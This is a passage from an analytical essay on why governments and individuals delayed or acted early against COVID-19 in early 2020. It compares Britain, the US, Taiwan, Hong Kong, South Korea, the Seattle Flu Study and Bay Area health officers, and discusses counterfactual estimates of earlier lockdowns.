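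The plan collapsed on Friday 13 March, when SAGE concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought, with perhaps thousands of new ones a day, and models indicated that the health service would be overwhelmed even with self-isolation and social distancing. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes how, around that time, one man wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in his notepad and the man beside him replaced the last two words with an expletive. On Monday 16 March the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home.

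### How few of the reasons concern embarrassment

The table sorts the main reasons in Hallett's account by the explanation each supports.

| Reason for waiting | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Scientists were unsure how readily the virus spread, especially from people without symptoms | Evidence |
| The country had few tests and poor surveillance | Capacity, which then left ministers short of evidence |
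| Officials assured ministers that the plans were robust | Evidence, about the country's readiness |
| Johnson expected the virus to come to nothing | Evidence or decision |
| Ministers knew the worst case but did not see it becoming likelier | Decision |
| Advisers feared that the public would tire of restrictions | None of the four |
| The devolved governments left London to lead | Capacity, or possibly social |
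| Johnson's attention was on other priorities | None of the four |

None of these reasons is fear of looking foolish. The closest is the devolved governments' reliance on London, which looks more like deference than embarrassment.

An inquiry might miss fear of embarrassment as a motive. Witnesses spoke under oath, with lawyers, about decisions that preceded many thousands of deaths. In that position, it is easier to say that the data were poor than that you were afraid of being laughed at. But Hallett also had candid private messages and diaries that people wrote without expecting a judge to read them. If ministers had privately believed a disaster was coming and hidden that belief from each other, we would expect more traces of it in those papers.

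Cummings, who was close to the decision, described something similar. He told members of Parliament in May 2021 that in early March more and more people were warning him the plan was wrong. He was frightened of pulling what he called the emergency string, because he might be mistaken and might persuade the prime minister to make a disastrous change of course. He said he should have done it sooner. He feared being responsible for a catastrophe, which is much more serious than social embarrassment, but the effect was the one Falkovich predicted. Someone with growing private doubts held back because the official plan had everyone else's approval and his alternative did not. Cummings had fallen out with Johnson by the time he gave this account, but this part of it does not flatter Cummings, which makes it easier to believe.

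In February 2020, British ministers could have bought tests, checked whether the plans existed and decided what they would do if the virus came, all without requiring anyone to stay at home. Some critics deny that there is a delay to explain. Freddie Sayers (2025), in *The Covid inquiry is a disgrace*, attacks Hallett for concluding that Britain's mistake was not locking down sooner, and for neglecting Sweden and the damage that lockdowns did to children. If he is right, waiting in March may have been wise, but that would not explain why ministers failed to prepare in February.

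### Governments that moved together

Britain was one of many countries that changed course in mid-March. Their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed in size, so it is doubtful that local conditions alone explain the similar timing. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) investigated the cause in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*.

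One study used a University of Oxford database to examine when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, introduced measures such as school closures and lockdowns. It modelled the timing of each measure to compare how well conditions inside a country and the decisions of other countries predicted it. If governments were judging the danger for themselves, a country with a worse outbreak or a weaker health system should have acted sooner, whatever other countries were doing.

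What other countries had done strongly influenced when governments acted. *COVID-19, and the pressure to emulate*, from USI, the university of one of the study's co-authors, reports that four of the main measures spread to about 80% of OECD members. It attributes the near-simultaneous timing to mimicry, especially of the geographically nearest countries, and says this pressure may have led some governments to close too early and others too late. *Follow my leader*, a later book chapter by Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, concludes that neighbours' decisions seem to have influenced the timing more than independent assessments of the epidemic did. Sebhatu and colleagues also found that stronger democracies reacted more slowly but were more sensitive to what other countries were doing.

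Governments could have acted on such similar dates without copying each other. When infections double every three and a half days, a country with ten times as many cases as its neighbour is only about twelve days ahead of it, so the two would close schools that far apart if each acted at the same number of cases. The stronger part of the finding is that a neighbour's decision helped to predict a country's own even after the researchers had accounted for that country's circumstances. But neighbours' decisions also coincided with influences that are hard to measure, such as the television pictures from Italian hospitals that reached every government in Europe in the same week.

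If governments did copy each other, they might have been learning from each other's decisions. When one country closed its schools, its neighbour learned that a government with similar scientists and hospitals considered the danger great enough to justify closing them. But governments could not have been learning that the closures worked, because infected people take several days to fall ill and longer to get a test result, and deaths lag by weeks. A government that copied a measure five days after its neighbour introduced it had not yet seen any of its effects. In March 2020 the evidence that lockdowns worked came mainly from China, and it had been public since February.

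Governments might instead have wanted political cover. A prime minister who closes schools when no other country has done so alone takes the blame for the disruption. If six neighbours have already closed theirs, she has to explain why she hasn't. Political cover is a form of social permission because it protects the person who acts from blame, though it has more to do with elections and newspapers than with embarrassment. The result for democracies fits this reading, because leaders who must face voters have more use for cover. Another explanation is that courts and parliaments slow decisions in strong democracies, and a neighbour's example may help governments win the arguments there.

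The most direct testimony comes from Neil Ferguson, an epidemic modeller at Imperial College London who sat on SAGE. In December 2020 he told The Times that he was sceptical of China's claims at first, but that as data accumulated he became persuaded its lockdown was effective. He and his colleagues still thought a European country could not get away with one. He said, "And then Italy did it. And we realised we could."

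Ferguson learned from China that a lockdown could stop the virus. Italy's national lockdown was too new to have visible results, so it added little evidence of that, but it showed him that a democracy could order its people to stay at home and that they would largely comply. This could count as evidence too, about what voters will accept, but it existed only because another government had acted first. Of everything known about governments in early 2020, it comes closest to what Falkovich meant by permission.

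### Two people who spoke first

Li Wenliang was an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019 he told a private online group of former classmates that seven people from the seafood market had an illness like SARS and were in isolation at his hospital. He asked them to warn their families but not to pass the message on. Within hours a screenshot of his message was circulating widely. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and state television repeated the announcement. Two days later the police called Li in and made him sign a letter saying that he had made false statements and severely disturbed public order.

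Li Wenliang went back to work after the police reprimanded him. Around 8 January he treated a patient carrying the virus, and he soon fell ill. He died on 7 February, and the news led to widespread grief and anger on the Chinese internet. In March, after an official investigation, the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

Li had warned people in the least visible way open to him, and he was punished when others made the warning visible. Fear of the police is different from fear of looking foolish, so his case explains little about why ministers in London or Washington waited. But it helps explain why they had so little information. The world would have heard about the outbreak without Li, because the city's own notices to hospitals leaked at about the same time and reached WHO on 31 December, as the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response describes.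 But doctors who had seen the police announcement had good reason to keep quiet about what came next, including infections among their own colleagues. Li was coughing by 10 January, but the public did not learn that medical staff were catching the virus until 20 January. Some of the uncertainty that excused other governments in those weeks existed because officials in Wuhan had made it dangerous to speak.

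Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases, could warn the public openly. On 25 February she told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States, and that the remaining questions were when it would happen and how many people would become severely ill. She said the disruption to everyday life might be severe. That morning she had told her children over breakfast that the family needed to prepare for it, and she had called their school district to ask about teaching online.

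She said this the day before the country found its first case that it could not trace to travel or a known contact. She based it on the spread of the virus in other countries, which was publicly known.

American share prices fell by about 3% on the day of her briefing, after a similar fall the day before. Several news organisations later reported that President Trump, who was on his way back from India, called his health secretary in a fury because her briefing had frightened the markets. The same afternoon his chief economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said on television that the country had contained the virus and that containment was "pretty close to airtight". The next evening Trump told the public that the risk remained very low, and he put the vice-president, Mike Pence, in charge of the response. Officials then had to clear their public statements with Pence's office. By the middle of March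 the CDC had stopped holding its regular briefings.

Messonnier's superiors blamed her for the effect of her warning without showing that it was false, and every other health official could see them do so. Hardly anyone laughed at her. For people in her position, speaking early risked their careers, and approval from friends or a blogger would not have reduced that risk.

Her warning also gave the American public about as clear a permission to act as it received before March. A senior official had said on the record that she was preparing her own family. Bank records show household spending starting to rise the next day, 26 February, though the first untraced case and the falling market could also explain the rise. Most people kept eating in restaurants for another two weeks. Within hours of her warning, the White House had told them there was little to prepare for.

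## Who acted early, and what made that possible?

On 25 February, the day of Messonnier's warning, a Seattle laboratory began testing swabs from a flu study for the coronavirus without government approval, and the mayor of San Francisco declared a state of emergency. By then, Taiwan had been checking passengers from Wuhan for eight weeks.

If people elsewhere were waiting for permission to act, the early movers should already have had it or found a way to act without it. If people elsewhere lacked the means or legal power to act, the early movers should have had more of both.

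### Taiwan

When Wuhan announced its 27 cases of pneumonia on 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease control agency, the Taiwan CDC, sent staff onto planes from the city to check passengers before they got off. Every other health agency could read the same announcement. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) describes the first 50 days of the government's response; two of its co-authors worked for the agency. The table lists the main steps. The date of the entry ban comes from *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*.

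| Date | Step | What Taiwan already had |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Health checks on flights from Wuhan | Quarantine staff and fever scanners at the airports, the scanners dating from SARS |
| 12 January | A laboratory test that took four hours | Experience of sequencing the SARS and MERS viruses |
| 15 January | Listing of the new disease in "class V" | A law that let officials quarantine people with diseases in that class |
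| 20 January | Opening of a central command centre | A plan for one, drawn up after SARS |
| 24 January | Two weeks' home quarantine for arrivals from Hubei | Local officials who could telephone each person daily |
| 7 February | Entry ban on foreigners recently in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau | Border records that officials could link to health records |

The early steps, such as meeting a few flights a day, took few of the agency's resources, so they were worth taking even if the chance of an epidemic was small. The agency also sent two experts to Wuhan in early January to learn more, according to *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak*. The steps that disrupted people's lives came after 20 January, when Zhong confirmed that the virus spread between people. Taiwan therefore started while it knew very little and took precautions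 in proportion to what it knew, with no special foresight about how bad the pandemic would be.

When the agency listed the disease as class V, it brought standing legal powers into effect. Doctors had to report suspected cases within 24 hours, and officials could isolate infected people at places the government chose. Ministers did not have to persuade parliament that a few dozen pneumonia cases in another country justified new powers. The law probably also gave officials some social permission to act, because using a procedure written for the purpose looks less alarmist than inventing one.

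Taiwanese officials had little reason to fear ridicule for acting early. SARS had infected 346 people in Taiwan in 2003 and killed 37. Many of the Taiwanese who lived or studied in China were about to come home for the presidential election on 11 January and the Lunar New Year, and Lin and colleagues describe the public as already anxious. Two weeks before an election, ignoring an unexplained pneumonia in China would have been a greater political risk for the government than checking too many passengers.

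The public also went further than officials asked. The Taiwan CDC advised that healthy people needed masks only in hospitals or crowded enclosed places, much as Western agencies did. But since SARS, many people had worn masks in flu season or on the underground, and they either had masks at home or hurried to buy them. The government responded by suspending mask exports at the end of January and then rationing masks through health insurance cards.

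Britain and the United States had few known cases partly because they tested few people, whereas on 12 February the Taiwan CDC decided to look for cases it might have missed. It searched insurance records for patients who had recently tested negative for flu but had severe symptoms, or whose pneumonia was not responding to treatment, and found 113. One of them tested positive on 15 February and died that evening. Officials traced his contacts and found three infected relatives, including a brother with no symptoms.

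By 18 February Taiwan had 22 confirmed cases, only five of them from local transmission. By early September it had recorded seven deaths and had not imposed a national lockdown, according to *The Use of Digital Tools to Mitigate the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

### Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, many residents acted before their government did. In *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions against coronavirus disease 2019 and influenza*, Cowling, Ali and colleagues (2020) telephoned about a thousand adults in each of three rounds and asked what they had done in the past week to avoid the virus. The first round took place on 20–23 January, when the city was finding its first cases and most official measures had not yet begun.

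| Precaution | 20–23 January | 11–14 February | 10–13 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wore a mask when going out | 74.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Avoided crowded places | 61.3% | 90.2% | 85.1% |
| Washed or sanitised hands more often | 71.1% | 92.5% | 93.0% |

By the second round, the government had closed schools, theme parks and several border crossings, so only the January figures describe people acting largely on their own. But just 22% of those contacted in January took part, and people who were worried about the virus may have been more willing to answer questions about it. There was also no earlier survey to compare the figures with. *Impact of early phase COVID-19 precautionary behaviors on seasonal influenza* offers a baseline of 45.5% wearing masks and 37.9% avoiding crowds to prevent flu, but it comes from 66 people, some of whom may have answered after the outbreak had begun.

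Flu also declined, which is better evidence that behaviour changed. Cowling and colleagues estimated that each person with flu infected 1.28 others on average in the two weeks before schools closed, and that this number fell 44%, to 0.72, in the first two weeks of closure. In two earlier winters, the New Year holiday had reduced it by only about 15%. Some of the apparent decline may have come from sick people staying away from clinics, but hospital admissions of children with flu also fell. *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 and influenza in Hong Kong* notes that nobody can separate the effect of masks from that of closed schools or emptier streets.

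The January survey also bears on the decision explanation. About 90% of respondents thought the disease would be serious if they caught it, but only 19% thought they were likely to catch it. Since 74.5% were wearing masks, more than half of all respondents wore one even though they didn't think they were likely to be infected. They did not treat a chance below one half as zero. People can evidently act on small chances of serious harm when the precaution is cheap and familiar.

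Mask-wearing in Hong Kong has varied widely between epidemics. Similar surveys by the same university found that 79% of people wore masks during SARS but at most 10% did during swine flu in 2009. Habit alone therefore doesn't explain why residents wore them in January 2020, when they treated the new virus as the return of SARS.

Hong Kong residents did not get their permission to act from the authorities. Only about a third of respondents believed that the government could take effective measures against the virus, and that share hardly changed between January and March. Masks are a highly visible precaution, and wearing one in London or San Francisco that February invited questions, while in Hong Kong, where three in four people wore them on the street, people without masks stood out. This gives the social explanation limited support, since it shows visible precautions spreading where they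 carried no stigma. It does not show that Londoners would have worn masks in January without the stigma, because they also had not lived through SARS and had less reason to think they were in danger.

### Two ways to approve a test

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on about 20 January. Seven weeks after South Korea began recruiting test makers, it had tested more than 290,000 people and the United States had run about 60,000 tests, according to a Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2020). South Korea's testing rate per person was about thirty times as high.

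On 27 January, with four known cases in the country, South Korean officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies away from their New Year holidays to a meeting in Seoul's main railway station. They said the country needed a test at once and promised quick approval. Two days later the disease control agency published its own testing method for the companies to work from. The government approved a kit from one of them, Kogene Biotech, on 4 February, and a second company's kit on 12 February. By 7 February, 47 hospitals and other medical institutions had trained staff, passed a proficiency test and begun testing, which raised national capacity from 2,000 people a day to 20,000. Brookings Institution (2021) counts four effective tests by the end of February.

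South Korea already had this capacity when the epidemic arrived. On 18 February officials identified a case linked to a secretive church in Daegu, and within days they began testing its roughly 9,000 local members, including people who felt well. About 40% of them tested positive.

South Korea could move this quickly because it had failed to do so five years earlier. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38, and critics attacked the government for being slow and secretive. Hospitals that wanted to test for MERS had no approved kits, and officials lost time working out which unapproved ones were reliable. Afterwards the country created an emergency approval system that let companies sell unlicensed tests for the duration of an outbreak. Officials first used it for Zika in 2016, when they took about 60 days to get private laboratories testing; in 2020 they took about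 ten. Shin reports in *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* that two dozen specialists had also held a rehearsal on 17 December 2019, working through a scenario in which a South Korean family caught an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China.

The American government relied, as it usually did, on the CDC to make the first test. On 4 February, the day South Korea approved Kogene's kit, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the CDC's. Within days, state laboratories reported that the CDC's kit gave unusable results. The CDC promised to replace the kits quickly but took more than two weeks, during which only five state laboratories could test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC’s early coronavirus test kits were likely contaminated, federal review confirms* (2020) reports that the kits had given positive results for purified water.

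The fault came mostly from how the CDC had organised the work. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found that the CDC had given the job to a small research laboratory with no written procedures for manufacturing kits. The laboratory's lead scientist had to devise them while making the test. Another CDC laboratory produced a flu test every year, but its procedures were specific to flu.

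A faulty kit need not have stopped other laboratories from testing, because American hospitals and universities can normally develop tests for their own patients without much federal review. But on 31 January the health department declared a public health emergency, which meant those tests needed emergency approval from the FDA. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University called this a paradox, since the same declaration made it easier to develop vaccines and drugs. The laboratories had to prove that their tests worked on samples of the virus, which were scarce.

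On 24 February the association of state and local public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. The agency's head, Stephen Hahn, replied two days later that false results could do serious harm and invited them to apply for approval. On 29 February the FDA allowed laboratories to start testing first and send in their paperwork within 15 working days. The United States recorded what was then thought to be its first COVID-19 death the same day.

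Hahn's worry was reasonable. A false negative sends an infectious person home to their family, and Alberto Gutierrez, who headed the FDA's testing office from 2009 to 2017, recalled that emergencies attract companies selling bad tests. South Korea handled the same risk by letting laboratories start testing, then running their first samples itself to see whether the results agreed. The American approach also failed to keep out bad tests, since the FDA had approved the test that most laboratories had to wait for, and it didn't work.

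Capacity explains much of this episode. American laboratories had scientists and equipment but no authority to use them. But the United States also had an emergency approval procedure, and the FDA said it had approved two tests within a day of receiving complete applications. South Korean officials used their procedure differently, seeking out applicants and telling them in advance that approval was coming.

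Officials in the two countries may also have feared different kinds of blame. Lee Sang-won, an expert at the Korean disease agency who attended the station meeting, said of MERS that "we were hurt so much, and we felt remorseful". His colleagues had learned what happens to officials who act slowly. Gutierrez said the FDA saw itself as the last line of defence against people cashing in on a health scare, and an agency with that view will worry more about approving a bad test than about approving a good one late. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, described a traditional public health rule against causing panic or going "over the top", which led American officials to keep testing narrow. That rule resembles the fear of looking alarmist, but it is a professional doctrine rather than a concern for one's own image.

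### The Seattle Flu Study

In January 2020, Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor in Seattle, and her colleagues had a test for the new virus and thousands of samples. They had been collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers around the city since late 2018 to learn how flu spreads. The first confirmed American case was a man who lived nearby. Officials monitored 70 of his contacts and none tested positive, but testing Chu's swabs could have shown whether officials had missed someone.

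The Las Vegas Sun's *It's just everywhere already*, a syndicated New York Times report based on emails and interviews, describes what happened when Chu tried to use them. The study worked mainly through research laboratories. Laboratories that give people medical results need a different certificate, which takes months to obtain, and the participants had not explicitly agreed to a coronavirus test. The state's epidemiologist, Scott Lindquist, supported Chu and wrote to the CDC for her. On 16 February a CDC officer replied that the team would have to ask the FDA. The FDA could not approve the test because the laboratory lacked the certificate, and a third agency, which runs the Medicare insurance programme, was responsible for the certificate rules. Chu and Lindquist kept asking, but the answer was always no.

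On 25 February the team began testing anyway. Within about two days a technician in the laboratory of Chu's colleague Lea Starita found a positive sample, and Starita asked the study's managers what to do. The team had broken one rule by testing and would break another by telling anyone the result, but it decided to inform local health officials.

The sample came from a teenager who had not travelled and had no link to any known case. California had announced an infection it could not trace on 26 February, so the virus was now spreading undetected in at least two states. Chu remembered thinking, "It's just everywhere already". The state laboratory, whose test kit had finally started working, confirmed the result the next morning. By then the boy had recovered and had just arrived at school. Officials sent him home and later closed the school.

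Later that day the researchers and Seattle health officials spoke by telephone with the CDC and the FDA. Lindquist remembered the message as "cease and desist". A day later the agencies partly relented, allowing the team to test new samples and report the results, but not to test the thousands already in its freezers. On 2 March the ethics board that oversaw the study at the University of Washington decided that in an emergency it would be unethical not to test and report. Starita's laboratory then tested some of the older swabs too and found infections dating from 20 February, a week before officials knew the virus was in the community. On 9 March state regulators, enforcing the Medicare rules, told the team to stop again until it had the certificate.

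By that date the team had tested swabs from 2,353 people who had enrolled online since the start of the year, and 25 had the virus. Only seven of the 25 had sought medical care. Testing only patients who saw a doctor and had either been to China or had contact with a known case would have missed most of the 25.

The team found that the teenager's virus shared a genetic variation with the first American patient's. They concluded that the virus had probably been spreading locally for about six weeks and might have infected hundreds of people. Geneticists later argued that the Seattle outbreak more likely began with a separate traveller in February. If they are right, testing the stored samples in January would have found nothing, but testing in mid-February might have given the city an extra week.

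This case separates legal authorisation from social permission more clearly than any other in early 2020. Chu's colleagues shared her concern, the state epidemiologist was writing letters for her, and nobody seems to have laughed at her. She still waited for weeks because she lacked a certificate and a signature.

The rules Chu broke had good purposes. Research participants need to know that scientists won't use their samples for whatever seems important at the time, and uncertified laboratories make mistakes. Chu and others argued for more flexibility in an emergency, without denying the ethical problem. No agency could grant that flexibility alone, so each could correctly refuse under its own rules, even though the ethics board later judged the overall result to be wrong.

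The FDA changed its policy on 29 February, a day after the telephone call, but the change can't simply be credited to Chu. State laboratories had been pleading for it since the 24th, and the agency was under growing pressure from elsewhere. Chu did change what people in Seattle knew, and Microsoft and Amazon sent their staff home five days after the call.

### Seven health officers in one call

San Francisco's emergency declaration of 25 February was the first by any American city mayor, according to *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a study of contact tracing in the city. The mayor, London Breed, used it to free money and staff for preparation. The city had no confirmed case, but she risked little by being wrong because the declaration closed nothing and placed no requirements on residents.

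Nearby Santa Clara County had more reason to worry. Its health officer, Sara Cody, later said at a Silicon Valley event that on 4 February the county had two of the country's 11 confirmed cases but had sent in only 5% of the samples, Local News Matters reported. With so few tests, she could see little of what followed. By 15 March, she could see that cases were rising exponentially and hospitals were filling up.

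KFF Health News' *The Inside Story Of How The Bay Area Got Ahead* reconstructs the events of Sunday 15 March 2020. That morning, San Francisco's health officer, Tomás Aragón, got a text from his boss asking him to set up a call with the neighbouring counties about "aggressive actions". On the first call, Aragón suggested that they jointly recommend that people stay at home. By the next, Sara Cody, Santa Clara County's health officer, was arguing that a recommendation would not work and that it had to be an order. She told the others that her county was two weeks behind Italy. Their lawyers worked into the early hours to draft the order. On 16 March, six counties and the city of Berkeley became the first places in the United States to order residents to stay at home except for essential needs, for three weeks from the following day. San Mateo County (2020) called the joint order a "bold, unified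 step". The seven jurisdictions had about 6.7 million residents, 258 confirmed cases and four deaths.

County health officers in California can issue binding orders without asking a mayor, a county board or the governor. Without that power, the calls on 15 March could only have led to a request for someone else to act. But the officers had the same power in February, so it cannot explain why they used it when they did. In Stanford Magazine, Cody describes realising over 48 hours that the existing restrictions were far from sufficient, which sounds like a response to evidence. She also told her colleagues that she would have acted sooner if she could have, which suggests that something other than the law had been holding her back, though neither account identifies it.

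Acting together helped each officer in a different way. Berkeley had not yet recorded any local transmission, so its health officer, Lisa Hernandez, would have found it hard to justify closing the city's businesses on her own figures, but on the call she could draw on Cody's. Cody had authority over only one county, and if she had acted alone, commuters would have kept bringing the virus back from the rest of the region. Matt Willis of Marin County, who was worried that people would call the order alarmist, could now tell critics that six other officers had read the evidence the same way. Anyone who wanted to punish an official for overreacting would have had to argue that all seven were wrong.

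A call also avoids the deadlock in Granovetter's model, where people who are each waiting for one other person to act never start. Each officer can say "I will if you will", and they can all act at once if they trust each other to keep the promise. These officers belonged to an association that met every month and dated from 1985, when San Francisco's health officer invited neighbouring health officers to dinner to discuss AIDS. They had planned for a flu pandemic together and were already discussing the coronavirus when Aragón's phone buzzed.

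The order was also less of a shock in this region than it would have been in most others. Many technology companies had already sent their staff home, and Italy had been under a national lockdown for a week.

After the seven officers acted, it was less risky for others to do the same. The officers shared their text with neighbouring counties, which soon issued similar orders, although Stanford Magazine reports that not all of those counties' health officers agreed with it. California issued a statewide order on 19 March. *Creatures of the state* reports that 163 American counties ordered people to stay at home before their states did. Governors also copied one another, as European governments had. *Following the Science* (Murray and Murray, 2022) found that governors' decisions depended more on when other governors acted than on scientific, political or economic conditions in their own states.

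### What the early movers shared

| Early mover | Past epidemic | Authority to act | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government | SARS | Standing powers over infectious disease | A public that was already worried |
| Hong Kong residents | SARS | None needed | Most other people on the street |
| South Korean officials | MERS | Emergency approval, created after MERS | More than 20 test makers |
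| Seattle Flu Study | None | Refused | Colleagues and the state epidemiologist |
| Bay Area health officers | AIDS, decades earlier | Full power to issue orders | Six other health officers |

A recent epidemic is the most striking of these conditions, and it could have worked in several ways at once. People who remember SARS expect a new coronavirus to be dangerous and read the evidence with that in mind. Their governments still have laws and fever scanners from that epidemic, and their neighbours won't find a mask strange. Taiwan and Hong Kong had all of these, so their success fits the evidence, capacity and social explanations about equally well.

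Remembering an epidemic was not enough on its own to make people act early. SARS killed more than 40 people in Canada, more than in Taiwan, and most of them were in or around Toronto. Yet in early March 2020 an etiquette adviser still thought it too soon for people in Ontario to refuse a handshake. Mainland China had the most SARS deaths, yet police in Wuhan silenced doctors who said that SARS was back. What people remember also depends on how the last scare ended. Britain's last scare was swine flu, which many people recalled as a fuss about nothing.

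Legal powers could even hinder the response. The American health department declared its emergency early, on 31 January, a day after WHO and nearly four weeks before San Francisco. But the declaration helped to keep hospital laboratories from testing for most of February, and by the middle of March the government did not know how many Americans had the virus or where they were.

Italy is a clearer case of moving early and faring badly. On 31 January, just after doctors in Rome had confirmed the virus in two Chinese tourists, the Italian government declared a state of emergency and stopped flights from China, earlier than most of Europe. By the end of March more than 12,000 people in Italy had died of COVID-19. The flight ban targeted arrivals from China and the testing rules focused on people with links to China, but the virus was already spreading in Lombardy. Annalisa Malara, an anaesthetist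 in the town of Codogno, has said that the protocol did not justify testing the patient who revealed the outbreak on 20 February, and that she was able to go ahead by taking responsibility herself. Like Chu, she found the virus by testing beyond what the rules called for. Taiwan's flight checks might now seem as ineffective as Italy's ban if the agency had not gone on to search for cases it had missed.

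Geography also helped some of the early movers. Taiwan could close itself off because it is an island. Arrivals fell from 2.26 million in January to 22,822 in April, according to *Seroprevalence Surveys for Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Antibody in Different Populations in Taiwan*. But Taiwan's position also put it at risk, because its ties with China were so close that one early model predicted it would import the second-highest number of cases outside China.

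Taiwan was lucky too. Before the outbreak on the Diamond Princess became known, the ship had called at a Taiwanese port and its passengers had gone ashore for the day. *Containing COVID-19 Among 627,386 Persons in Contact With the Diamond Princess* describes how officials used mobile phone data and other records to find everyone who might have come into contact with them, and found no infections in that group. The tracing was impressive, but most infected people pass the virus to nobody, and tracing more than 600,000 people would have been much harder if the passengers had infected some of them.

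The Bay Area's health officers had the advantage of working in a wealthy, densely populated region. Feyman, Bor and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state*, used location data to measure how much stay-at-home orders reduced people's movements. The average reduction was 12 percentage points, but the estimates for individual states ranged from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 11. Orders reduced movement more where people were richer and lived closer together.

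New York City's stay-at-home order came four days after the Bay Area's. About a month later, the city had recorded more than 14,600 deaths, while the 13 jurisdictions in the Bay Area health officers' association, with a similar population, had recorded about 215. If deaths double every three days, a four-day delay multiplies them by about two and a half, but New York's toll was nearly 70 times as high. Most of the gap must have come from other factors, such as how many infected travellers had arrived in each place in February, when neither was testing enough people to count them.

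## Did acting early pay, and were the early movers right or lucky?

New York and the Bay Area differed in too many ways for their death tolls to show the effect of acting four days earlier. Epidemiologists have instead tried to measure it with counterfactual estimates. They model one country's epidemic, adjust the model until it reproduces what happened, and run it again with the measures starting on a different date.

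### What a week was worth

The best-known estimate for England comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), by a group that was based mainly at Imperial College London and included Ferguson. Their model splits the population of each of England's seven health service regions by age, treats care home residents separately, and follows people from infection to recovery, hospital or death. The group adjusted the model to match records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and test results, then changed the lockdown date in the model.

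| Start of lockdown | Estimated first-wave deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

On this estimate, locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives, which the UK's Covid inquiry reported as a 48% fall in deaths. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the possibility that the model itself is badly built.

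Simple arithmetic suggests a larger reduction in deaths. When infections double every 3.5 days, they quadruple in a week, so a lockdown one week earlier would have begun when the epidemic was a quarter of the size. If the rest of the epidemic had shrunk in proportion, there would have been 75% fewer deaths.

The estimate is lower partly because lockdown did little at first for care homes. Infections among residents kept rising even as people in the community saw less of each other, and the risk to residents peaked on dates ranging from 31 March in London to 20 April in the East of England. Care homes accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths by 1 August. If those deaths had stayed the same and all the others had fallen by three quarters, the total would have fallen by 54%.

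In reality a smaller epidemic would have brought less virus into the homes, so part of the gap must have other causes. Infections may have grown more slowly than the simple calculation assumes. If they doubled every five days, they would grow 2.6-fold in a week, and acting a week earlier would prevent 62% of them. An earlier lockdown also leaves more people who can still catch the virus.

Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions, so some of the 23,000 might have died that winter instead. Ending the lockdown two weeks later would have made less difference, preventing about 8,300 deaths by 2 December.

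Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) did the same for the United States in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. They fitted a model of linked local epidemics to reported infections, reported deaths and movement data. In the first version of their paper, which Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) summarised that May, they estimated that the same measures one week earlier would have prevented 62% of reported infections and 55% of reported deaths. According to a Johns Hopkins review of that version, the study groups all the measures together, which makes it less useful for choosing between them, and its results apply mostly to densely populated cities.

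Other models give similar answers. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of these models, includes an estimate that China would have had about 352,000 cases if its measures had come five days later and 41,000 if they had come five days earlier. For Germany, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19 reveals the effectiveness of interventions* estimated the effect of moving restrictions by five days, and the review puts the difference in total cases at threefold or more. Both results are consistent with infections doubling in slightly more than three days. The models agree largely because infections in all of them grow exponentially until the measures begin, so their agreement is little extra evidence that any one of them is right.

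### The word "established"

The Inquiry wrote in the executive summary of its November 2025 report that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's watchdog for official statistics, objected to that wording in a letter to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026. He thought "established" implied far more certainty than any model can offer and could mislead the public. He had no formal authority over the report and said he was not questioning its conclusions.

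He also pointed out that the summary misdescribed the scenario behind the 23,000. The government had asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home a week later. Ferguson confirmed to Humpherson's office that the model had moved both steps a week earlier, to 9 and 16 March. The summary described an order on 16 March with no earlier request. In that case the virus would have spread freely for an extra week before the order, so the saving would probably have been smaller. Neither side estimated that saving.

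In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive". He said the main report had used more careful language and the Inquiry had since tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. But he held that the finding stood, because Hallett had based it on all the evidence before her, including a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. On the second problem, he replied that the published paper had not made clear what the model had moved a week earlier. That may excuse the Inquiry's mistake, but the summary still presented the 23,000 deaths as the result of ordering the lockdown a week late, when the figure is for doing everything a week late.

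### Were infections already falling?

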